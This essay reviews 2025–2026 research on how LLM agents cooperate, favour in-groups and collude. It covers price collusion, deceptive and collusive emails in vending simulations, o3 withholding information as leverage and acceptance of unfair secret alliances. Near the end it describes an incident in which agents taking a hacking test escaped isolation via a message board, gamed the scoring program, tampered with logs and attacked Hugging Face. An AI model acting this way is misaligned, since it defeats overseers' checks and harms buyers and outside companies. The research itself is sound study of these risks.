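All of the agents in Chen's societies were models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked whether agents would also favour one another over people. They split 64 agents into two groups and had each one divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a matrix like Tajfel's. The middle column treated the recipients equally. Columns nearer one end gave the insider more and the outsider less, at a rate that varied between three sets of matrices.

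When both groups were agents, they chose columns that favoured the insider in all three sets. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared, and they chose columns near the middle, as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group. Wang and colleagues think that the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which holds back a bias they learned from human writing. But the norm seems to depend on what the agent believes, because the bias persisted when the agents weren't sure that the others were human.

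The agents in this experiment gave away points that they could not keep, so the experiment may overstate the bias between agents, as may other versions of the task in which the agent gives up nothing. The lack of bias against humans is also hard to interpret, because models may treat people fairly whenever they can identify them as human, or may only detect that a question about discriminating against humans has an expected answer. A test in which agents had to give something up to be fair to humans would be more informative.

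### A preference for machine-written text

A model can also favour machine-written text without being told who wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two items, one described by a person and one by a language model. The models chose the machine-described item more often than human judges did. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI assistants that buy goods or select academic papers may therefore favour other AI agents, and people who write with AI, over everyone else.

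The experiment covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote a description of every item, and all five then chose between each description and a human one. They saw every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose it 36 per cent of the time.

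The human judges are there to rule out a simpler explanation, that the machines wrote better descriptions. For products, this seems unlikely, since people mostly preferred the human text. The result for papers is less clear. In an early draft, *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues found that human judges also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, and they called the evidence of discrimination there inconclusive. The draft's judges were a small number of research assistants.

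None of this shows that a model prefers its own writing. Suppose models A and B each write descriptions, and both then choose between machine-written and human-written text. The table shows how often each model picks the machine's version.

| | Chosen by A | Chosen by B |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by A** | 90% | 80% |
| **Written by B** | 70% | 60% |

Model A picks its own text more often than it picks B's, and more often than B picks A's text. This is because both models prefer A's text to B's, and A is more likely than B to pick machine-written text in general. On average, the models pick their own text 75 per cent of the time, the same rate at which they pick each other's, so neither shows a special preference for its own text.

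Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published data, which contain 21,828 valid choices, to compare how often models chose the machine's text when they had written it themselves and when another model had. The *own-model premium* is the first share minus the second.

| | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
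| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three together | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

The combined premium is too small to distinguish from zero. Żatuchin also shuffled which model counted as the "own" model for each writer, in all 120 possible ways, and 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The experiment would very probably have detected a combined premium of 0.05, but a premium of about 0.04 or less remains possible. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. The models in this experiment share a preference for machine-written text, and any preference for their own is much smaller.

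Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the answer matters to the company's business, but the data are public, so others can check the calculation. A more important limit is that none of the five models is recent. Studies of models that grade written answers give mixed results. In one comparison of 20 models that Żatuchin cites, eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

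### Cooperating with a similar player

Models may still treat each other differently when they know they are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma once, after telling each how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without a score, every recent model defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

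The other three did not follow this pattern:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of its games, but at higher scores its cooperation fell back to zero.
- GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed the two moves at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

Each model played only ten times at each score, so the exact percentages are rough.

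This isn't necessarily loyalty, though it could look like it. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma again, and she thinks that he will make the same choice as her with probability *b*, and will otherwise defect. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when he matches her and nothing when he doesn't, so she expects 2*b*. If she defects, Ben defects either way and she gets 1, so she should cooperate whenever *b* is above one half, even if she is completely selfish. If she thinks that Ben will otherwise do the opposite of what she does, she expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*, from defecting, so she should cooperate only when *b* is above three quarters. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, and occasionally that he would do the opposite.

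Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theory. A strategy that everyone follows is stable if no player expects to gain by switching when each other player has probability *b* of making the same switch. At *b* = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which a player assumes nobody else will change. At *b* = 1 the players are exact copies, and only the strategy that is best when everyone follows it is stable. In their prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is the only stable outcome when *b* is above one half.

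Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. According to *causal decision theory*, Ann should consider only what her choice will cause. Her choice doesn't cause Ben's, so she should defect however similar they are. *Evidential decision theory* lets her treat her choice as evidence about what Ben will do. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100 per cent.

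Kundu and colleagues had another model check the players' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model. *Superrationality*, the argument that players who think alike should each make the choice that would be best if they all made it, became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The written reasoning may not reveal everything that produced the choice, but it contains little sign that the models wanted similar players to do well. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two were the same model.

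A dictator game with a copy would be a better test of loyalty, because the copy makes no choice, so a selfish player would have no reason to be generous in the hope that the copy would do the same.

It made little difference to the models whether the researchers said a similarity score reflected answers to ethics questions, personality tests or an expert-level exam. Only DeepSeek and Gemma seemed to treat scores supposedly based on dice rolls and coin tosses, which can't predict how anyone will play, as noise. Even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Calculating the odds that the other player will make the same choice can't explain that. The word "similarity" may encourage cooperation on its own, much as people are more helpful to a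 stranger who shares their birthday.

When the researchers calculated scores from the models' actual answers, the source did affect cooperation, because it changed the scores. Models agreed so rarely on the expert-level exam that they defected on each other nearly every time. They agreed often on moral questions and personality tests, and with scores from those sources they cooperated enough to gain about 72 per cent of what full cooperation would have added. Two models that fail different exam questions could still play the game the same way.

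In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other player was running the same model, then compared the players' joint earnings with those at a Nash equilibrium of each game. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark in nearly all of the two-player games. The study had no comparison group that played against a different model, so the gains may not all come from knowing that the other player was a copy. Many of the smaller models did badly, sometimes nearly as badly as possible, in games where the best outcome requires the players to choose differently. This fits the idea that copies tend to make the same choice. The smaller models also coordinated much less well in teams.

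### Groups that know each other's model family

Kundu and colleagues found that information about similarity can help two players cooperate. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that information about model families can make a larger, mixed group cooperate less well. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, into two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote members out by a two-thirds majority until the group was small enough. In every round, each agent voted and messaged two others of its choice. All the agents won or lost together, so none could gain by siding with its own family.

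The agents saw either no family names, true family names or shuffled ones. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow one another's votes, and scored how closely the clusters matched the family names. A score near 0 means the clusters were unrelated to the names, and 1 means they matched exactly.

| What agents saw | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
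| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

When the names were shuffled, the clusters followed the false names much more closely than the true families, so the agents weren't drawn to others built like themselves. Colours such as teal and coral also divided the agents, so a model family's reputation can't explain the split. With true family names, groups took 30 per cent more rounds on average and generated 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. They also did worse when the elected leader had to answer a difficult science question for the group.

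"Cooperation" in these games means reaching a joint decision, and no agent gave up anything to help another, so the result doesn't contradict Kundu and colleagues' finding. In their game, each player had a selfish reason to defect, and the similarity score gave it a selfish reason to cooperate instead. Here the agents already wanted the same outcome, and the names only gave them a reason to listen to some members more than others. In both experiments, the models responded to what the researchers told them about the other players, whether or not it was true.

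Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found that agents can also be biased in whose answers they accept. They had each agent play an invented person based on a description. An agent that had answered a question correctly was then shown two different wrong answers, one from an agent playing a similar person and one from an agent playing a very different person. It was more likely to switch to the similar agent's wrong answer, and the bias grew as the two agents differed more in how similar they were to it. Two of the three models also largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar agents. The bias almost disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions. All three models, including GPT-4o, are older.

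## What an AI agent's cooperation in games does and does not show

A company that wants to know whether an AI agent will treat customers, rivals and the public decently might look at how well it cooperates in games. To get from a high score to trust, we need four premises:

1. The agent cooperates in test games.
2. It will cooperate in other settings too.
3. It cooperates out of regard for the other players.
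4. That regard extends to people outside the game.

If all four are true, we have good reason to trust the agent with outsiders. But an agent might cooperate everywhere out of self-interest, or care only about its partners.

### Whether agents cooperate at all

Tewolde and colleagues told the models they tested to maximise their own points. In one-shot games, the newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in about 80 per cent of its public goods games.

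Most of the same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules. One change let players agree on a contract with payments that depended on each player's choice. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma again, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They agree that anyone who defects alone must pay the other 2 units. If Ben cooperates, Ann now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by cooperating whatever Ben does, even if she cares only about herself.

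Another change added a mediator, a program that plays for anyone who hands over their move. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect otherwise. The models wrote the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over four games. Zero means everyone defected, and 100 means everyone cooperated.

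| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-shot game, no changes | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and the records of past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A cooperation score depends heavily on the rules of the test. In the games with new partners, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one with no record.

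The instruction to maximise points may explain much of the defection. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their models no goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each, and could join a group whose members rewarded or fined one another. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the study adapted (18.3). Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less (5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview).

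Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily increase cooperation and may even reduce it. Their data only partly fit this conclusion. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one, though its results at the high setting varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues also found that newer models defected whether or not they were reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

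### When helping costs nothing

People who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, although a person's choice in one game only weakly predicts their choice in another. To see whether a model's cooperation extends beyond dilemmas, we can look at a task where the helper gives up nothing.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) split 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece for free and keep its own copy, so the best policy was to ask for what it needed, send whatever others asked for and submit finished tasks at once.

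Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as a program following this policy. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent, and the smaller o3-mini 50 per cent. Across eight models, general ability and performance were almost uncorrelated (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

A model could do badly because it was unhelpful or because it was incompetent, so Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time:

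| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When a program answered every request, o3 did nearly as well as possible, so it understood the task. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 did very badly. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both tests. The method isn't perfect, because o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play but did far worse once the requests were automatic, possibly because the large number of requests changed how it behaved.

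A model can be unhelpful even when it loses nothing by helping and has been instructed to help. A small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. This suggests that o3 cooperated when it had something to gain, as a selfish agent would.

### What models give as their reasons

We can't tell from a cooperative choice alone whether it came from concern for others. In the contract game, Ann cooperates even if she is completely selfish, so an observer learns nothing about her concern for Ben. We learn less about players' motives from their cooperation when a mechanism is better at getting selfish players to cooperate.

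Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most for themselves. Without any mechanism, joint earnings fell from 7 to 2 per cent of the possible gain. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, they rose to at least 99 per cent. This cooperation came from selection for individual success and did not require any model to care about another.

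Tewolde and colleagues had another model search the players' written reasoning for 15 possible justifications. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing the strategic equilibrium, while dislike of unequal outcomes and conformity to social norms almost never appeared. In the one-shot games, only a few responses from one model mentioned trust or the players' joint welfare. These models had been told to pursue their own points, so their reasons may partly reflect that instruction. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models no goal, the groups that cooperated tended to reason in more prosocial terms.

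In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, 39 per cent of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans, but Gemini wrote about fulfilling requests "to build goodwill", which could mean kindness or an attempt to gain future favours. Written reasoning may also justify a decision after the fact instead of causing it.

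If an agent in a one-off game helped someone who couldn't repay it, that would be better evidence of regard for others than cooperation that could be repaid, especially if the instructions didn't mention the agent's own score.

### Cooperation that outsiders pay for

A model that cares about the other players may not care about anyone else. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for a resource and each got a share in proportion to its bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2 units. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and has 0.5 left after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has 0.9 left.

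Yao and colleagues told the agents in a prompt that lowering bids together would leave every bidder better off, and the agents learned to do it. The researchers describe this as the best outcome for social welfare, but they count only the bidders. The operator who collects the bids gets 1 unit without this cooperation and 0.2 units with it. The total for the two bidders and the operator is 2 units either way, so the agents' cooperation moved 0.8 units from the operator to themselves. When the researchers told the agents to consider only the current round, the agents bid selfishly, which was better for the operator.

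Sellers can also harm buyers by cooperating with each other. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that language models setting prices for competing firms settled on prices above the competitive level, even when the researchers varied the prompts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether this still happens when the sellers are less alike. They used DeepSeek-R1 and made some sellers patient, by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted.

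| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers, one with less data on rival prices | 7% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | about 0 |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

As in laboratory markets with people, collusion became hard once there were four or five sellers. It also weakened when one seller was less patient or had less information than the other. But when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the two raised prices by 21 per cent, with the larger leading and the smaller following. So buyers can't rely on differences between sellers to protect them. A formula simulated the buyers in these experiments, so the models never faced a person who would have to pay the higher prices.

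A high price doesn't show that the sellers reached an agreement. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied what competing agents wrote to one another. In each of 20 simulations, typically four agents ran vending-machine businesses in the same place for a simulated year. Their instructions told them to run the business profitably and didn't mention collusion or honesty. Thirteen models sent a total of 2,583 emails.

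Li and colleagues classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. About a fifth of those were collusive, or roughly one email in 40. Li and colleagues didn't count pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum, which is cooperation between rivals that need not cost customers anything. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices for snacks and water "to keep margins healthy for everyone", where "everyone" meant the sellers.

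These numbers count messages rather than price increases, so they don't show how much customers lost. The classification also relied on a language model, although models from two other companies gave similar overall rates (11.5 and 10.4 per cent). Still, the agents colluded without being told to. More successful models were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails, and an agent was more likely to send one after receiving one.

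### Small groups within a larger one

Agents may also cooperate with a few partners against the rest of their own team. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents schedule meetings, assign software jobs and arrange hospital transfers. All the agents were supposed to maximise the team's joint result, but the researchers let two of them talk privately. They call it collusion when a subgroup works against the shared goal.

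Compared with teams where nobody could talk privately, the pair gained an advantage over their teammates in 11 of 19 models when they were not told to favour themselves. This rose to 15 of 19 when the researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined result. The first result is weak evidence on its own, because about half of the models would show some advantage by chance if private talk made no difference. Chance would produce 15 or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

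The private talk may also have helped simply because the pair could communicate more. It had little effect on the whole team when nobody told the pair to favour themselves. Some pairs planned to serve their own interests but then mostly acted in the team's, so anyone judging by their messages would have overestimated the harm.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage to share with one other player, and told them it was unfair to everyone else. The models could refuse without penalty, but ten of the twelve accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, often while acknowledging that the advantage was unfair.

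Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the advantage. When the researchers described it neutrally, Qwen accepted 58 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the type of advantage, and Claude 100 or 49 per cent. Both accepted harmless tools much less often under the same neutral wording, so they weren't just accepting every offer. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16 per cent.

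The researchers then let four small models use the advantage in two games. In a bluffing game, the allies averaged about 32 points per game, compared with about 10 when nobody had the advantage. In a game about a shared orchard, the scores of players outside the alliance largely stopped growing. Two allies who protect each other would look highly cooperative if an observer scored only how they treated each other.

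### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated on a far larger scale and harmed a real company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in separate environments that should have kept them isolated. They found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

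Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the test's scoring program to accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

About 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report. METR concluded that they wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. If so, they seem to have had no particular grievance against Hugging Face. The company was an outsider harmed by their cooperation, as customers are harmed by a cartel.

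The agents also carried out the attack together, sharing what they learned over several days. An agent cheating alone could hardly have sustained that effort. The agents' willingness to help one another made them more dangerous to the company. At least one agent reportedly judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

This evidence has limits. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was closer to their assigned task than it would be for an agent that answers customers' emails. The investigators also worked quickly from records that weren't fully reliable, and counted 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined as spoofed. But the agents did to a real outsider what researchers had previously seen only in simulations.

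### Why a low score isn't reassuring either

When cooperation among agents can hurt outsiders, an agent that defects is safer in some cases but not all. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, short-sighted sellers charged competitive prices, which was good for buyers. Patient sellers were just as selfish but charged 22 per cent more. The two kinds of seller differed only in how far ahead their instructions told them to look.

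An agent that defects in a one-shot dilemma may therefore collude when it expects to meet the same rivals again. Suppose three imaginary agents face these situations:

| Agent's concern | One-shot dilemma, nobody else affected | One-shot dilemma where cooperating costs an outsider more than the players gain | Repeated pricing where high prices leave some buyers without the product |
|---|---|---|---|
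| Only itself | Defects | Defects | Colludes |
| The other players | Cooperates | Cooperates | Colludes |
| Everyone affected | Cooperates | Defects | Competes |

The standard test is the first situation, where the selfish agent scores low and the other two score high, so it can't distinguish the agent that is loyal to its partners from the impartial one, which cares about everyone. In the second situation, as in Delaney and Jacobson's game, the selfish agent and the impartial one look the same, so a tester needs both situations to tell all three apart.

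Refusing to cooperate can also be harmful. When o3 kept information from its fellow agents, the group finished fewer tasks and no outsider benefited. In the vending simulations, about two thirds of the misaligned emails made false claims to another business. A low cooperation score could come from conscience, selfishness, confusion or a willingness to deceive.

The most direct way to test whether cooperation in games predicts collusion would be to score many models on both ordinary cooperation games and collusion, then correlate the scores. The experiments above had other aims, but a few models appear in more than one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most helpful model in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, yet collusion made up a noticeable part of its misaligned emails in the vending simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games and refused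 every advantage described as unfair in the offer, but it also sent some collusive emails.

A model that helped freely and one that usually defected both colluded in the same simulated market. Two models can't establish a correlation, and the researchers used different prompts and payoffs, but the results show that a model can collude whether its cooperation score is high or low.

### How far the comparison with people holds

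Much of what we know about cooperation and outsiders comes from studying people, and it may not apply to AI agents. Language models have no evolved group psychology. They had no ancestors who fought neighbouring groups, and they don't need relatives to help them survive a bad harvest. If human loyalty comes from that history, we shouldn't expect it in a model.

Much of the harm to outsiders comes from the payoffs. A buyer pays more when two sellers agree to keep prices high, whether the sellers are friends, strangers or programs. A game without outsiders also can't measure concern for outsiders, whoever plays it. And AI models can pick up human habits from human writing without having evolved them, as their favouritism between arbitrary groups suggests.

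Prosocial people often hold back when helping their group begins to cost outsiders money, which is somewhat reassuring. But if models lack the human psychology behind loyalty, as the objection holds, they may also lack whatever makes people hold back.

A second doubt is that a model's instructions and training determine its behaviour. A line in a prompt can turn a competing seller into a colluding one, whereas a person's character stays roughly the same from game to game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted one unfair advantage 14 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, although it still always accepted the other. On this view, a cooperation score describes a model together with its prompt, and is weak evidence about the model in general.

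This is a strong objection to the second premise, but it doesn't make outsiders safer. The vending agents colluded without being told to, so leaving collusion out of the prompt isn't enough to prevent it. Prompts that tell agents not to collude can help, as Keppo and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to use them. Training also changes how agents behave. Among the vending agents, rates of misaligned email varied more than four times as much between versions from the same company as between companies, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

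Copies of a model may also vary less than people do. In experiments with bystanders, some people hold back while others don't. Zeng and Rudzicz found that a model given the same offer repeatedly often accepted every time or refused every time, and that small changes of wording moved it from one to the other. A company that runs a thousand copies of such a model with the same prompt may get the same decision from all of them, with no reluctant minority to slow the others down. That won't always happen, since roughly 500 of the agents on the message board in July didn't join the attack. But testing a model under a single wording is riskier than testing one person in a single game, because a mistake about the model could be repeated in every copy.
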